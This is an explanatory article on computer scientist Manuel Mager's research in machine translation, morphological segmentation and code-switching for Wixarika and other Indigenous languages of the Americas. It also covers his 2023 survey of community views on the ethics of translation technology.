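# Manuel Mager: a career in language technology for the Indigenous languages of the Americas

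## Training in Mexico and the first Wixarika–Spanish translator, to 2018

Manuel Mager (in full, Jesús Manuel Mager Hois) is a computer scientist from Mexico who builds and studies language technology for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. He works mainly on Wixarika, a Uto-Aztecan language of western Mexico that many outsiders call Huichol. He belongs to the community that speaks it, who are also called Wixarika. In *Traductor estadístico wixarika*, Mager Hois, Barrón Romero and Meza Ruiz (2016) presented a translator from Wixarika into Spanish, which was, as far as they knew, the first application of language processing to Wixarika. Mager later did a doctorate in Stuttgart and held research posts at Amazon and in Mainz, and he co-organises the AmericasNLP workshops on technology for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History (INAH)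 hosted a lecture by him in September 2026, and its bulletin on the event, *En conferencia, debaten los retos de las lenguas indígenas* (2026), describes him as an academic at the Universidad Iberoamericana.

Very few people worked in the field when Mager entered it. *Challenges of language technologies for the indigenous languages of the Americas* (Mager, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2018) found language-processing work on only about 35 of the region's roughly 900 Indigenous languages.

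Mager studied informatics at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), where he finished his thesis in May 2015. Its title, as listed on the University of Stuttgart's staff page *Manuel Mager*, presents the Fringe Search algorithm as superior to the better-known A* for finding paths across a grid. In February 2017 he completed a master's in computer science at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana with a thesis on a Wixarika–Spanish translator. Carlos Barrón of that university and Iván Meza of UNAM advised him. He told the newspaper La Jornada in an interview that he was drawn to the project by the computational challenge of two languages with almost nothing in common and by the wish to be closer to the culture of his Wixarika father, whose language he did not then speak (Olivares Alonso, 2017, *Desarrollan primer traductor automático wixárika-español*).

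### Basic terms, through Wixarika

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by computer. Most MT systems learn from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. Mager Hois and colleagues put the minimum for an ordinary statistical system at about 100 megabytes of aligned text. Nobody could collect that much for Wixarika, which has roughly thirty to fifty thousand speakers and few written texts. Its stories and the songs of the pilgrimage to Wirikuta are oral. Wixarika is therefore a low-resource language, one with too little digital text or annotation to train standard systems for a given task.

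Wixarika has no settled spelling standard, and the little text that exists follows several conventions. Most native speakers write with 18 symbols, including a plus sign for one vowel, but other conventions write that vowel as *ü* or as a barred *i*. A program that compares strings of letters will treat two spellings of the same word as different words.

The harder problem is the structure of Wixarika words. *Probabilistic Finite-State morphological segmenter for Wixarika (huichol) language* (Mager, Carrillo and Meza, 2018) gives the example *nep+ka'ukats+k+*, "I don't have a dog". It divides into six morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning: *ne*, *p+*, *ka*, *'u*, *ka* and *ts+k+*. The last is the stem, "dog". *Ne* marks a first-person possessor, the two *ka* morphemes together mark negation, *'u* refers to a visible object, and *p+* allows the noun to serve as a verb.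 A language is polysynthetic if its words can join so many morphemes that one word can express a whole Spanish or English sentence. Spanish is fusional, so one ending can carry several meanings, as the *-o* of *hablo* ("I speak") marks person, number and tense.

Long words are hard for a system that learns by counting. The Wixarika corpus that Mager's group later assembled has 56,037 running words and 17,131 different forms, so each form appears only about three times on average. Many appear just once, and a program can learn little from a single occurrence.

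### The 2016 translator

The team chose statistical translation because hand-written rules, which many earlier projects for Indigenous languages had used, require a full grammar, and nobody had published one for Wixarika. They changed one step of the statistical method.

The standard method begins with word alignment. Given a Wixarika sentence *f* and its Spanish translation *e*, the program has to work out which words correspond, and nobody has marked the links. It treats the alignment *a* as a hidden variable and adds up the probability over all possible alignments:

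p(f | e) = Σₐ p(f, a | e)

The program starts from rough guesses about which words match, counts how often each pair would be linked if the guesses were right, revises the guesses from the counts, and repeats. If *ki* keeps turning up in sentences whose translation contains *casa* ("house"), the link between them strengthens. A word with no equivalent in the other language can link to an empty position. The program then collects short phrase pairs from the best alignments and records how often each Spanish phrase goes with each Wixarika one.

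To translate a new sentence, a decoder searches for the Spanish sentence with the best combined score for how well its phrases match the Wixarika ones and how probable it is as Spanish according to a separate language model. There are far too many candidates to check them all, so decoders use shortcuts. The paper's list of these includes the A* algorithm; in his undergraduate thesis, Mager had preferred Fringe Search to A*.

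Linking whole words works tolerably when the words of two languages correspond roughly one to one, but those of Wixarika and Spanish don't. The paper gives the example *ik+ ki p+kahekwa*, "this house is not new", in Spanish *esta casa no es nueva*. The first two words are easy to match, but the third, *p+kahekwa*, covers three Spanish words, *no es nueva*. A program that links whole words can at best store *p+kahekwa* as a unit, which doesn't help it translate the same verb without the negation, because it treats that form as a different string of letters. Small changes in Spanish can also correspond to large ones in Wixarika. "I want to stay here" is *'ena nep+nehayewakeyu*, while "I want you to stay here" is *ya nep+tinaki'erie 'ena pem+kunauni*.

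So the team split the verbs before aligning anything. They wrote a finite-state transducer, a machine that reads a word from left to right and moves between states, each of which allows only certain morphemes next. They took these morphemes from published descriptions of the language. The transducer splits *p+kahekwa* into *p+*, *ka* and *hekwa*. Then *ka* can link to *no*, *hekwa* to *nueva* and *p+* to *es*, and each link can be reused in other sentences. The transducer also splits the verbs in every new sentence before the decoder starts.

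Mager Hois and colleagues kept every morpheme to lose as little information as possible. This went against the textbook advice of the time for languages with rich morphology, which was to split off the morphemes that behave like separate English words, leave others attached to the root, and discard those with no equivalent.

They tested the system on 100 sentence pairs from a book that prints Wixarika text alongside its morphology. Word error rate (WER) is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into a reference translation, normally divided by the length of the reference. Translation edit rate (TER) is similar, but moving a block of words also counts as a single edit. Lower scores are better on both measures.

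| System | WER | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 38 | 0.84 |
| Words split into morphemes | 25 | 0.46 |
| Split, with a label on each morpheme | 21 | 0.46 |

The WER and TER columns are inconsistent if the WER figures are percentages. TER allows every edit that WER allows, plus block moves, so it should be equal or lower on the same sentences, but 0.84 is much higher than 38 percent. The paper gives no unit for WER, so that column may hold raw counts. Splitting the words helped considerably by both measures. It is much less clear whether the labels helped, since they changed one measure slightly and the other not at all.

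In the sample outputs, the system left *neki* untranslated without word splitting, but produced *mi casa*, "my house", with it. For *'aki p+tuxa*, the whole-word system gave *'aki es blanca*, and the splitting system gave *tu casa blanca*, "your white house". The second translation is better but lacks the verb *es*, probably because *p+* was not matched to a Spanish word once it was split off.

The result supports the idea that splitting verbs makes alignment easier when the vocabulary is already covered, but a test this small can show very little else. All 100 pairs came from one book, the system translated only with affixes and words that occurred in that corpus, and the paper describes no separate set of unseen sentences. The experiment did not test how the translator would handle an ordinary paragraph of Wixarika.

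The paper also avoided BLEU, then the usual score for machine translation, as unsuitable for so small a corpus with segments of varying length. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Later work on these languages mostly uses ChrF, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference in short sequences of characters, from 0 to 100 (higher is better), and ChrF++, which counts words as well. These scores are useful for polysynthetic languages because a long word with one wrong prefix still earns partial credit, where a word-based score would give it none.

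By March 2017 the translator was on a UNAM server, free for anyone to use, and covered about 800 phrases. Olivares Alonso compared this with the 2 million behind similar English–French systems. Mager had tested the translator in Zoquipan, the town in the Nayarit highlands his family comes from, and in San Andrés, Jalisco. Friends and relatives helped him improve it. The article gives no scores or user responses from either place, so the trials show that speakers saw the tool but not whether it helped them. Mager hoped it would let Wixarika speakers with no Spanish use phones and social networks, and help with official documents and court hearings, but 800 phrases were far too few for those uses.

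### More text and a better analyser

Both weak points, the tiny corpus and the hand-built splitter, got attention over the following year. For the corpus, a native speaker fluent in Spanish translated fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen and the Brothers Grimm. Mager, Carrillo and Meza describe the result in *The Wixarika-Spanish Parallel Corpus*. It has 8,967 different phrases, about eleven times what the 2017 translator had. But it contains only fairy tales, and it is in the Nayarit dialect, whereas the group's carefully segmented words came from a grammar of the Jalisco variety. A system trained on one and tested on the other would therefore face a difference in dialect as well as in genre.

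The new analyser did morphological segmentation, the splitting of words into morphemes, as a separate task. Linguists had described the Wixarika verb as a row of slots, 18 before the stem and 23 after it, each of which accepts a particular set of morphemes or stays empty. The slot affects meaning, as *ne-* is a possessive in position 3 and a pronoun in position 16. Mager and colleagues built the slots into a transducer with 131 affixes and 374 stems. The transducer found several legal splits for many words, so they added a statistical model to choose among them, based on which morphemes tend to follow which and trained on words that linguists had already segmented. When the transducer found no legal split, usually because it lacked the stem, the system used Morfessor, a general-purpose program that infers morphemes from recurring letter sequences.

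On 400 test words, Morfessor alone reached an accuracy of 0.376 at best. The transducer reached 0.478 when it took the split with the fewest pieces, and 0.580 when the statistical model chose the split using three-morpheme sequences. The fallback raised that to 0.600. With only 679 segmented words for training, a list of slots from a grammar book clearly worked better than a general learning method. Still, about two in five words were segmented wrongly, and those errors would carry over into any translator built on this system.

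### The Americas in 2018, and what Spanish leaves out

In August 2018, shortly before leaving for Stuttgart, Mager presented two papers at a conference in Santa Fe, New Mexico. One was the survey, written with Meza and two UNAM colleagues, Ximena Gutierrez-Vasques and Gerardo Sierra. It placed the Wixarika work within a much wider shortage of language resources. The Americas are home to almost 40 percent of the world's approximately 140 language families, yet the survey found only one treebank (a corpus with the grammatical structure of each sentence marked) for any Indigenous language of the continent. It contained 2,000 sentences in Quechua and Spanish.

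The number of speakers was a poor guide to how much work a language had received. Shipibo-Konibo, with about 26,000 speakers in the Amazon, had a parallel corpus of 11,800 sentences, a small tagged corpus and an online dictionary. Quechua, with around nine million speakers, still had too few corpora and tools. North American languages such as Haida and Cree had drawn more research than many languages to the south with more speakers. Much seems to have depended on whether a team happened to work on a language.

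Mager and colleagues also reported tests by Mager and Meza on five languages of Mexico, including Wixarika, in which the older statistical approach translated into Spanish better than the neural one. Neural networks, which learn translation as one large numerical model, had by then overtaken statistical systems for the major languages, but they needed far more text than anyone had for these five. With the survey, Mager and colleagues published an online list of corpora, tools and papers, open to additions. The list became the Naki project, which Mager discussed on the podcast Data Skeptic.

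In the other paper, *Lost in Translation*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2018) set out to count the morphemes that have no counterpart in Spanish. Such morphemes had been a problem for the 2016 translator, but the earlier work had not measured it. They compared three Uto-Aztecan languages of Mexico: Wixarika, Nahuatl and Yorem Nokki (also known as Mayo). The co-authors included Katharina Kann (later Katharina von der Wense), with whom Mager had begun to work the year before.

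The material suited the question unusually well. It came from a series of books, published by El Colegio de México, in which linguists put the same questionnaire to speakers of different languages. Three of the books gave 594 closely matched phrases per language, with the words already segmented by hand. *Mexican Indigenous Corpora*, Meza Ruiz's slides on the group's plans, lists the series as a source of minimal corpora for many more languages. The team also segmented the Spanish side, ran a standard alignment program in both directions, and counted the tokens (words or morphemes) that the program left unlinked.

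| Language | Unlinked when translating into Spanish | Unlinked when translating from Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Wixarika | 62% | 35% |
| Yorem Nokki | 62% | 26% |
| Nahuatl | 45% | 28% |

In Wixarika, the morpheme most often left unlinked was *p+*, the prefix in *p+kahekwa*. Linguists call it an asserter, and Spanish has no direct equivalent. It went unlinked 294 times and was linked 4 times. The prefix *u-*, which marks an action as within the speaker's sight, went unlinked 102 times out of 104.

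For example, "She always asks us for tortillas" is *Ella siempre nos pide tortillas* in Spanish. In Wixarika, the verb alone, *p+tatiutiwawiriwa*, has eight morphemes, including the stem *wawi*, "ask". *Ta* is "us", and *wa* marks the habit that Spanish expresses with *siempre*. Other morphemes mark that the action is repeated and that it takes place where the speaker can see it, but the Spanish sentence expresses neither. In Yorem Nokki, the same sentence has only one morpheme without a direct translation.

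However, the percentages overstate the loss. Mager and colleagues point out that some unlinked morphemes do have Spanish equivalents, such as *ne-* for the first person and *ti-* for a question, and that the aligner probably missed them because there were only 594 phrases. The Wixarika side also has 4,702 tokens and the Spanish side 3,594, so a strict one-to-one pairing would leave more than 1,100 Wixarika tokens unlinked even with a perfect aligner. The individual morphemes are stronger evidence than the percentages, because a linguist can explain why *p+* and *u-* have no Spanish counterpart.

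The missing information causes more trouble in translation from Spanish into Wixarika. A system that translates into Spanish can drop *u-* and still produce a good sentence, but one that translates into Wixarika has to choose a form that shows whether the speaker can see the tortillas being asked for, which the Spanish does not specify. A human translator can sometimes infer this from context, but a program that works one sentence at a time has no context to use. *Lost in Translation* hypothesized that this explained much of why translation into these languages scored worse than translation out of them, but it had measured only alignments, not finished translations. Four years later, *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning* (2022) used the hypothesis to predict that if neural systems leave out what the Spanish does not supply, their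 output should have shorter words, shorter sentences or both, compared with the reference translations.

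## Doctoral research at the University of Stuttgart, to 2024

Mager worked in the Digital Phonetics group of the University of Stuttgart's Institute for Natural Language Processing. Ngoc Thang Vu supervised his doctorate and was the main examiner. The co-examiners were Alexander Fraser and Mager's regular co-author Katharina von der Wense. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) gave him a doctoral grant, and a German Research Foundation project on mixed German and Turkish paid for some of the work. He took his oral examination on 16 February 2024.

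In the thesis *Low Resource NLP for Polysynthetic Languages*, Mager Hois (2024) asked whether neural networks can learn to segment polysynthetic words from little data, how much segmentation affects machine translation, and how to handle code-switching, the mixing of languages in one conversation, sentence or word. The thesis also draws on an interview study, published in 2023, about the ethics of translation.

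The experiments used small networks trained on a few hundred words or several thousand sentences. In the thesis, Mager mentions large language models such as GPT-4 mainly to say that these languages have far too little text to train one. His rankings of methods predate current large models and therefore may not hold for them.

### Segmenting words from a few hundred examples

Mager had started on the first question before the thesis. *Fortification of Neural Morphological Segmentation Models for Polysynthetic Minimal-Resource Languages* (Kann, Mager Hois and colleagues, 2018) covers four related languages of Mexico: Wixarika, Nahuatl, Yorem Nokki and Mexicanero, a variety of Nahuatl with about a thousand speakers. The words came from the El Colegio de México books also used for *Lost in Translation*. The Wixarika training set had 665 words.

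They used an encoder-decoder network. The encoder reads a word letter by letter and turns it into lists of numbers, and the decoder then writes the word out again with boundary marks between the morphemes. If *w* is the word and *c* the segmented version, the network computes

p(c | w) = ∏ₜ p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, w)

so each symbol it writes depends on the word and on what it has written so far. For *neki*, "my house", it should produce *ne|ki*.

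Most of this job is copying, and a network can practise copying without any help from a linguist. Kann and her co-authors therefore gave it a second task, which was to reproduce a string unchanged. The strings could be real words that nobody had segmented or random letters such as *kwanisk*. A marker at the start of each input told the network whether to segment or copy, and training maximised the two tasks together:

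L(θ) = Σ log p(c | w) + Σ log p(a | a)

Here *a* is a string to copy and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, which both tasks share. In a simpler variant, Kann and colleagues added the copied strings to the training data as if they were segmented words, with no marker. The drawback is that the network may then learn to leave real words whole. Kann and colleagues reported that these methods improved on the plain network in all four languages. They also trained one network on all four languages at once. It matched or beat the separate networks with close to 75 percent fewer parameters, since one model replaced four.

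The thesis later compared these networks with conditional random fields (CRFs), an older statistical method that labels each letter to mark where morphemes begin and end. The thesis also added a way to use unsegmented text. Morfessor, the general-purpose program used as a fallback in the 2018 Wixarika analyser, first segmented the text. The network then trained on that imperfect output, followed by the words segmented by linguists. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of predicted morphemes that are correct with the share of correct morphemes the system found.

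| Language | CRF | Plain network | With copying task | Trained on Morfessor output first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wixarika | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| Nahuatl | 87.8 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Raramuri | 89.8 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Mexicanero | 92.8 | 93.1 | 93.2 | no raw text |
| Yorem Nokki | 91.1 | 89.7 | 90.5 | no raw text |

Neural networks can do the task with little data, but their advantage over the older method is small, and in Nahuatl the CRF scored higher. The copying task changed the score by less than one point in every language. For Wixarika, it is unclear whether the task raised or lowered the score, because a 2022 paper on the same data reports 83.75 for the system that used it, while the thesis reports 81.75. The extra raw text made a more consistent difference, but the team had none for Mexicanero or Yorem Nokki.

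### Restoring the original morphemes

All these experiments used surface segmentation, which splits a word as it is written. This works badly when morphemes change shape as they join. Canonical segmentation restores the standard form of each part. In *Tackling the Low-resource Challenge for Canonical Segmentation*, Mager, Çetinoğlu and Kann (2020) give the English example *collision*, whose surface segmentation is *collis+ion* and whose canonical segmentation is *collide+ion*. In Tepehua, a language of eastern Mexico, *iklakadíkdi* ("I am small") is canonically segmented as *ik-laka-tikti*.

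Özlem Çetinoğlu was a colleague in Stuttgart, and Kann was by then at the University of Colorado Boulder. They borrowed two models from work on generating inflected words. One was a pointer-generator network, which at each step either copies a letter from the input or produces a new one. The other builds its output by inserting, deleting or copying one letter at a time. During training, a program uses the known answer to work out the best edits at each point, and this model learns to imitate them.

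The team tested the models on Tepehua and on Texistepec Popoluca, which had one reported native speaker left in 2005. They had 900 words for each language and trained the models on 100 of them. For comparison, they simulated the same shortage in English, German and Indonesian by using only 100 of the 8,000 training words available.

The edit-based model got 37.4 percent of Popoluca words and 28.4 percent of Tepehua words entirely right, 11.4 and 6.5 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The plain encoder-decoder network got only 4.1 percent right in Tepehua, partly because it changed letters that it should have copied. It did this in 44 percent of development words, against 4 percent for the edit-based model. When the team used all 8,000 words in the other three languages, the plain network did slightly better, so built-in copying helped mainly when examples were scarce.

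The simulated results were much better. Also trained on 100 words, the edit-based model reached 51.0 percent in English, 51.5 in German and 61.1 in Indonesian. A researcher who had tested only on those languages would have expected the model to get about half the words right in Tepehua, but it got little more than a quarter right.

Cutting down a large dataset reproduces the shortage of examples but does not change the language. Mager and colleagues suggest that complex morphology explains the gap. In the Tepehua data, 32 percent of words have more than three morphemes, compared with under 2 percent in German and almost none in English. The need to restore changed forms probably explains less, since 54 percent of the German words need it, close to the 57 percent in Popoluca.

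The simulation also favored English, German and Indonesian because the team reduced their training sets but kept all 1,000 development words, which help decide when to stop training. Popoluca and Tepehua had 100 development words. A language with only 100 segmented words to train on would be unlikely to have another 1,000 for development, so part of the gap may come from the test design.

### Does better segmentation give better translation?

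The 2016 translator had worked better when words were split. By the time of the doctorate, almost every neural translation system split words, usually by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which uses no grammar. BPE starts from single letters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In Wixarika, *p* and *+* occur together so often that BPE would probably join them early, and *p+* is a morpheme. But BPE would also join the end of one morpheme to the start of the next if those letters occurred together often enough.

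In *BPE vs. Morphological Segmentation* (2022), Mager, Oncevay, Vu, Kann and colleagues tested whether real morphemes would work better than BPE units. They paired Spanish with each of four languages: Wixarika, Nahuatl, Raramuri (a Uto-Aztecan language of northern Mexico) and Shipibo-Konibo. For Raramuri, the team took example sentences from a 1976 dictionary and modernised their spelling. The training sets ranged from about 7,400 phrases for Wixarika to 14,200 for Nahuatl.

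The team used the same translation network throughout and always split the Spanish with BPE, so only the segmentation of the Indigenous language changed. Supervised methods, such as the CRF and the networks of the previous experiments, had learned from words segmented by linguists. The unsupervised methods, which had only raw text, were Morfessor and two programs developed from it: FlatCat, which also sorts the pieces into categories, and LMVR, which limits the number of different pieces and cuts common words more often.

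The table gives ChrF scores for BPE, the two newer unsupervised methods, and the best supervised method in each direction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over BPE.

| Direction | BPE | FlatCat | LMVR | Best supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wixarika to Spanish | 30.5 | 31.4* | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| Nahuatl to Spanish | 37.6 | 37.0 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| Raramuri to Spanish | 32.6 | 35.1* | 33.9* | 27.1 |
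| Shipibo-Konibo to Spanish | 32.6 | 33.4 | 32.6 | 31.1 |
| Spanish to Wixarika | 31.2 | 35.1* | 33.8* | 28.5 |
| Spanish to Nahuatl | 40.3 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 30.3 |
| Spanish to Raramuri | 29.6 | 29.5 | 33.8* | 24.1 |
| Spanish to Shipibo-Konibo | 36.5 | 37.6 | 39.0* | 25.2 |

At least one unsupervised method beat BPE significantly in five of the eight directions. For Nahuatl, however, BPE scored highest in both directions, although its lead over LMVR was not significant in translation from Spanish. The largest gains, about four points, came in translation into Wixarika and Raramuri.

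These results support morphological segmentation in general less strongly than they may seem to. Plain Morfessor, which also looks for morphemes, scored below BPE in all eight directions, and neither FlatCat nor LMVR was consistently better than the other. Picking the winner for each direction after seeing the test scores also gives the morphological methods several chances to beat a single BPE system. There is good evidence that FlatCat or LMVR was worth trying for these languages with this amount of data. Mager and colleagues left open which method is best.

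Most surprisingly, the supervised methods found morphemes far more accurately than the unsupervised ones, but all of them led to significantly worse translations than BPE in every direction. The best supervised system in each language had an F1 score of 80 or above, against 60 to 68 for the best unsupervised one. The pointer-generator network was the best segmenter of Raramuri, with an F1 score of 90.1, but it scored 14.0 in translation from Spanish into Raramuri, less than half of BPE's 29.6. In Shipibo-Konibo, BPE matched the linguists' morphemes more closely than any unsupervised method did, but LMVR still gave better translations into the language.

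The paper offers two explanations. One is that networks that write their output letter by letter can produce pieces that don't exist, leaving the translation system with symbols that weren't in its training data. An analysis found the most unknown symbols in the output of one such network and the fewest with BPE. The other explanation is that the supervised methods had overfitted to clean examples from linguistics books, which differ from the text to be translated. In Wixarika, for instance, the segmented words and the translation corpus differed in dialect and genre.

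The mismatch seems to matter more. A CRF only places boundaries and can't add letters, but it also did badly, scoring 16.3 in translation from Spanish into Raramuri. Further evidence in the thesis comes from the network trained first on Morfessor's output. The raw text for that training came from the translation corpora, so it contained the vocabulary and spelling the network would later have to segment. This network averaged 34.3 in translation from Spanish, compared with 25.6 for the same kind of network without that step and 34.4 for BPE. Exposure to the right text thus brought the network level with BPE, but not above it.

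When Gaser, Mager and colleagues (2023) later translated mixed Arabic and English text into English, the segmenters that used morphology were again best at segmentation but worse at translation. Combining BPE-style and morphological splitting worked best with very little training data, but with more data it was not significantly better than frequency-based splitting alone. The gains for Wixarika and Raramuri might therefore shrink if those languages had larger corpora, a possibility Mager acknowledges in the thesis.

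### Words in two languages

Most Wixarika speakers who write online also write Spanish, and they sometimes combine the two inside one word. The thesis gives the example *ne'iwa pecansadox+*, "my brother, you are tired". The second word has the Spanish *cansado*, "tired", between the Wixarika *pe*, "you are", and the ending *x+*. Programs that identify the language of each word would usually label all of *pecansadox+* as "mixed". A program that detects the writer's mood would then miss *cansado*, the part that expresses it.

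In *Subword-Level Language Identification for Intra-Word Code-Switching* (2019), Mager, Çetinoğlu and Kann proposed a finer task, in which a program splits a mixed word where the language changes and labels each part. The example becomes *pe* (Wixarika), *cansado* (Spanish) and *x+* (Wixarika). Words in a single language stay whole, even if they contain many morphemes.

The team collected and hand-labelled 985 sentences from public Facebook posts and comments by 34 users. Of roughly 8,300 tokens, 177 were mixed words, most often a Spanish root with Wixarika affixes. About one sentence in six contained such a word. These figures don't measure how common mixing is in everyday writing, because the team chose only threads that contained it. They also adapted an existing collection of German and Turkish tweets.

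The team proposed a segmental recurrent neural network, which scores possible cuts and labels together and chooses the best combination. A two-step system, which labels each word first and then splits those labelled as mixed, cannot split a mixed word that the first step misses. On the mixed Spanish–Wixarika words, the network reached an F1 of 68.5 for the cuts and 77.2 for the labels, compared with 58.5 and 73.4 for the best two-step system.

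For German and Turkish, the new model again split mixed words better, scoring 53.0 against 40.6, but the two-step system was slightly better at labelling. Over all words, mixed or not, the approaches scored almost the same. The Spanish–Wixarika test set had only 216 sentences, with about 40 mixed words if these were spread evenly, so a few words could shift the scores noticeably.

### Translation with artificial mixed text

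Mager Hois then used mixed text to train translation systems. A native Wixarika speaker from Zoquipan translated about 1,500 mixed phrases into both Wixarika and Spanish. Mager Hois reserved more than half of this real dataset for testing.

Artificial data took less work to make. A program went through Spanish WhatsApp messages and Wixarika Facebook posts and replaced every word it found in a 767-entry dictionary with its translation. For example, *Cuándo lo veas sabrás cuál* ("when you see it you'll know which") became *kepaukwa lo veas sabrás cuál*. Because the dictionary was so small, the program could alter fewer than a third of the sentences, and it usually changed only one word in each. It produced 763 phrases.

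Mager started with a translation model for ten Indigenous languages that had won a 2021 competition. Adding mixed text labeled as a separate language generally worked better than the thesis's other method of adding it. The table gives the ChrF scores for the separate-label method.

| Direction | No mixed text in training | Artificial mixed text | Real mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to Wixarika | 30.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |
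| Wixarika to Spanish | 25.4 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| Mixed to Wixarika | 27.0 | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| Mixed to Spanish | 21.5 | 33.3 | 43.0 |

For ordinary sentences, artificial mixed text improved translation into Wixarika by about one point but did not improve translation into Spanish. The thesis concludes that artificial text helps more overall than real text, but the table supports this only for translation into Wixarika. Real text did better for translation into Spanish with both kinds of input.

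The benefit was much larger when the input itself was mixed, with the score rising from 21.5 to 43.0. Some of that gain may reflect copying, because much of the input is already Spanish and a system can score well by leaving those words unchanged. In one of the thesis's samples, the system kept the Spanish half of a sentence and dropped the Wixarika. In another, only the system trained on real mixed text translated *muxuri* as *guamúchil*, the Mexican name of a tree with edible pods.

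Most of the sampled translations between ordinary Spanish and Wixarika had the wrong meaning, and Mager called the systems' output "far from usable" in the thesis. Some errors were still informative. Wixarika has no single word for a rainforest, so the human translator had described one as hot and green. For the Spanish *Era una selva tropical*, "It was a tropical rainforest", the system trained on real mixed text produced *era verde y caliente*, "it was green and hot".

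## The 2023 interview study on the ethics of translation

Before he went to Stuttgart, Mager had taken a position on who should control translation technology. By 2016, partners of Microsoft's translation service had built closed systems for Yucatec Maya and for the Otomí of Querétaro. Mager and his colleagues ended their paper on the Wixarika translator by proposing a free-software tool instead, which people in Indigenous communities could use for their own purposes, such as translating books and texts they chose themselves.

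That proposal was based on the assumption that communities would want a translator. During his doctorate, Mager worked with Elisabeth Mager of UNAM, Kann and Vu to ask speakers whether they did. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager et al., 2023) combines a review of earlier writing on ethics with a survey of 22 people from Indigenous communities. It includes a full Spanish translation so that the participants and their communities can read it.

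### Why Indigenous languages raise further questions

The label "low-resource" does not describe a language's speakers or their history. Mager and colleagues point out that many Indigenous communities are small, use their language to define who they are, and have a colonial history in which researchers took part. In *Translation and data ethics*, Moorkens and Jannet (2026) make a similar distinction between copyright, ownership and bias, which are issues for all translation data, and the further issues that minoritised language communities face.

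Translation has been a colonial tool. The main example in the 2023 paper is SIL International, formerly the Summer Institute of Linguistics, a Christian organisation that translated the Bible into many Indigenous languages in the twentieth century and, by this account, tried to change their speakers' cultures. According to a footnote, SIL's role is controversial, and many of these communities were already Christian, but in others missionary translations caused divisions. One example is the Wixarika community of Zoquipan, where Christians who used the SIL translation set off an internal conflict. Mager states in the footnote that he belongs to this community.

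Secrecy is another concern. Some communities have encoded sensitive knowledge in their language, including secret parts of their religion. Speakers also rely on the language for ordinary privacy, because only family and neighbours understand it. Assemblies use it to keep their decisions and strategies from outsiders. A good translation system would remove that protection, so this harm, unlike the harm from mistranslation, gets worse as the technology improves.

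The case for building machine translation systems is also strong. Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, and Mager and colleagues think this obliges both states to translate their laws and official documents. Neither has done so, and machine translation could help human translators with the work.

### The survey and its answers

Mager and colleagues looked for participants by writing to people through project websites and public accounts, approaching people whom at least one of them already knew, and posting an open call on social media. The 22 volunteers were language activists, teachers and community leaders. The study covered three Andean communities (the Aymara, the Quechua and the Kichwa of Otavalo) and nine from Mexico and Central America (the Chatino, Maya, Mazatec, Mixe, Nahua, Otomí, Tenek, Tepehuano and Zapotec). It did not include Mager's own community,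 the Wixarika.

Participants filled in a form with 12 questions, all but one of them in Spanish, and gave no names, ages or genders. Two longer interviews followed, with a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist. Mager and colleagues do not report these interviews separately but say they confirmed the main findings.

Of the 22 participants, 17 (77.3 percent) said their community did not restrict the sharing of its language with outsiders. One wrote that nobody has the right to restrict its spread. The other five said that there were restrictions or that it depended. Mager and colleagues conclude from answers like these that researchers cannot assume a community will welcome their work.

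Mager and his coauthors also report that a strong majority of respondents thought machine translation would benefit their language, though many saw at least some danger. The questionnaire supports the claim of benefit only indirectly. Its one numerical question on the subject was how dangerous a translator would be, from 1 to 5, and someone who sees little danger may still not want one. One respondent asked whether the question meant dangerous for speakers or for the linguist. The next question was what advantages a translator would have, which presumes that it has some.

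Still, the written answers are mostly favourable and often specific, though one respondent saw no advantages. Others mentioned hospitals, government offices, teaching, a higher status for the language, and conversation with people who speak no other language.

The respondents' main worry was poor translation, especially of cultural concepts that exist only in their language. One respondent feared that the language's many variants would lead "experts" to standardise it. Mager Hois likewise argued in his thesis that models should handle variation rather than require speakers to change their language. Another respondent thought people might use a translator instead of learning the language, and another thought outside organisations would profit from it.

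The paper understates how often respondents mentioned religion. Mager and colleagues write that most answers named no topic that would be harmful to translate, and they rank religion second. But in the full list of answers, which Mager Hois reprinted in the thesis, seven respondents named no harmful topic and nine named religion, ceremonies or sacred knowledge. One explained that ritual words have great force when spoken and that people should not say them out of context. Another objected to Western religion.

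Respondents also disagreed about medicine. Fourteen chose medicine and health as a good subject for translation, one fewer than chose everyday talk. But two listed medicine as harmful and another listed cures, perhaps because they were thinking of traditional healing rather than clinical care.

The question about who should hold the translation data produced the widest split. The table gives the shares from a chart in the thesis.

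| The data should be | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Public, without restrictions | 32.4% |
| Owned by a community body | 29.4% |
| Owned by the speakers who made the translations | 20.6% |
| Owned by the research group that compiled it | 17.6% |

These shares match 34 answers (11, 10, 7 and 6) but not 22, so some people probably chose more than one option. The options also mix ownership with access, although a community can own a corpus and still publish it. One respondent wanted roughly that, with the data made public only if the community consented.

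Opinion was almost evenly divided on releasing an experimental system that translates badly. The paper gives 54.8 percent in favour and 45.5 percent against, which adds up to more than 100. The thesis's chart gives 54.5 percent in favour, which would be 12 of 22. The favourable option described the release as a chance to follow the system's progress and help with corrections, so those who chose it did not necessarily approve of releasing a bad translator that nobody could correct.

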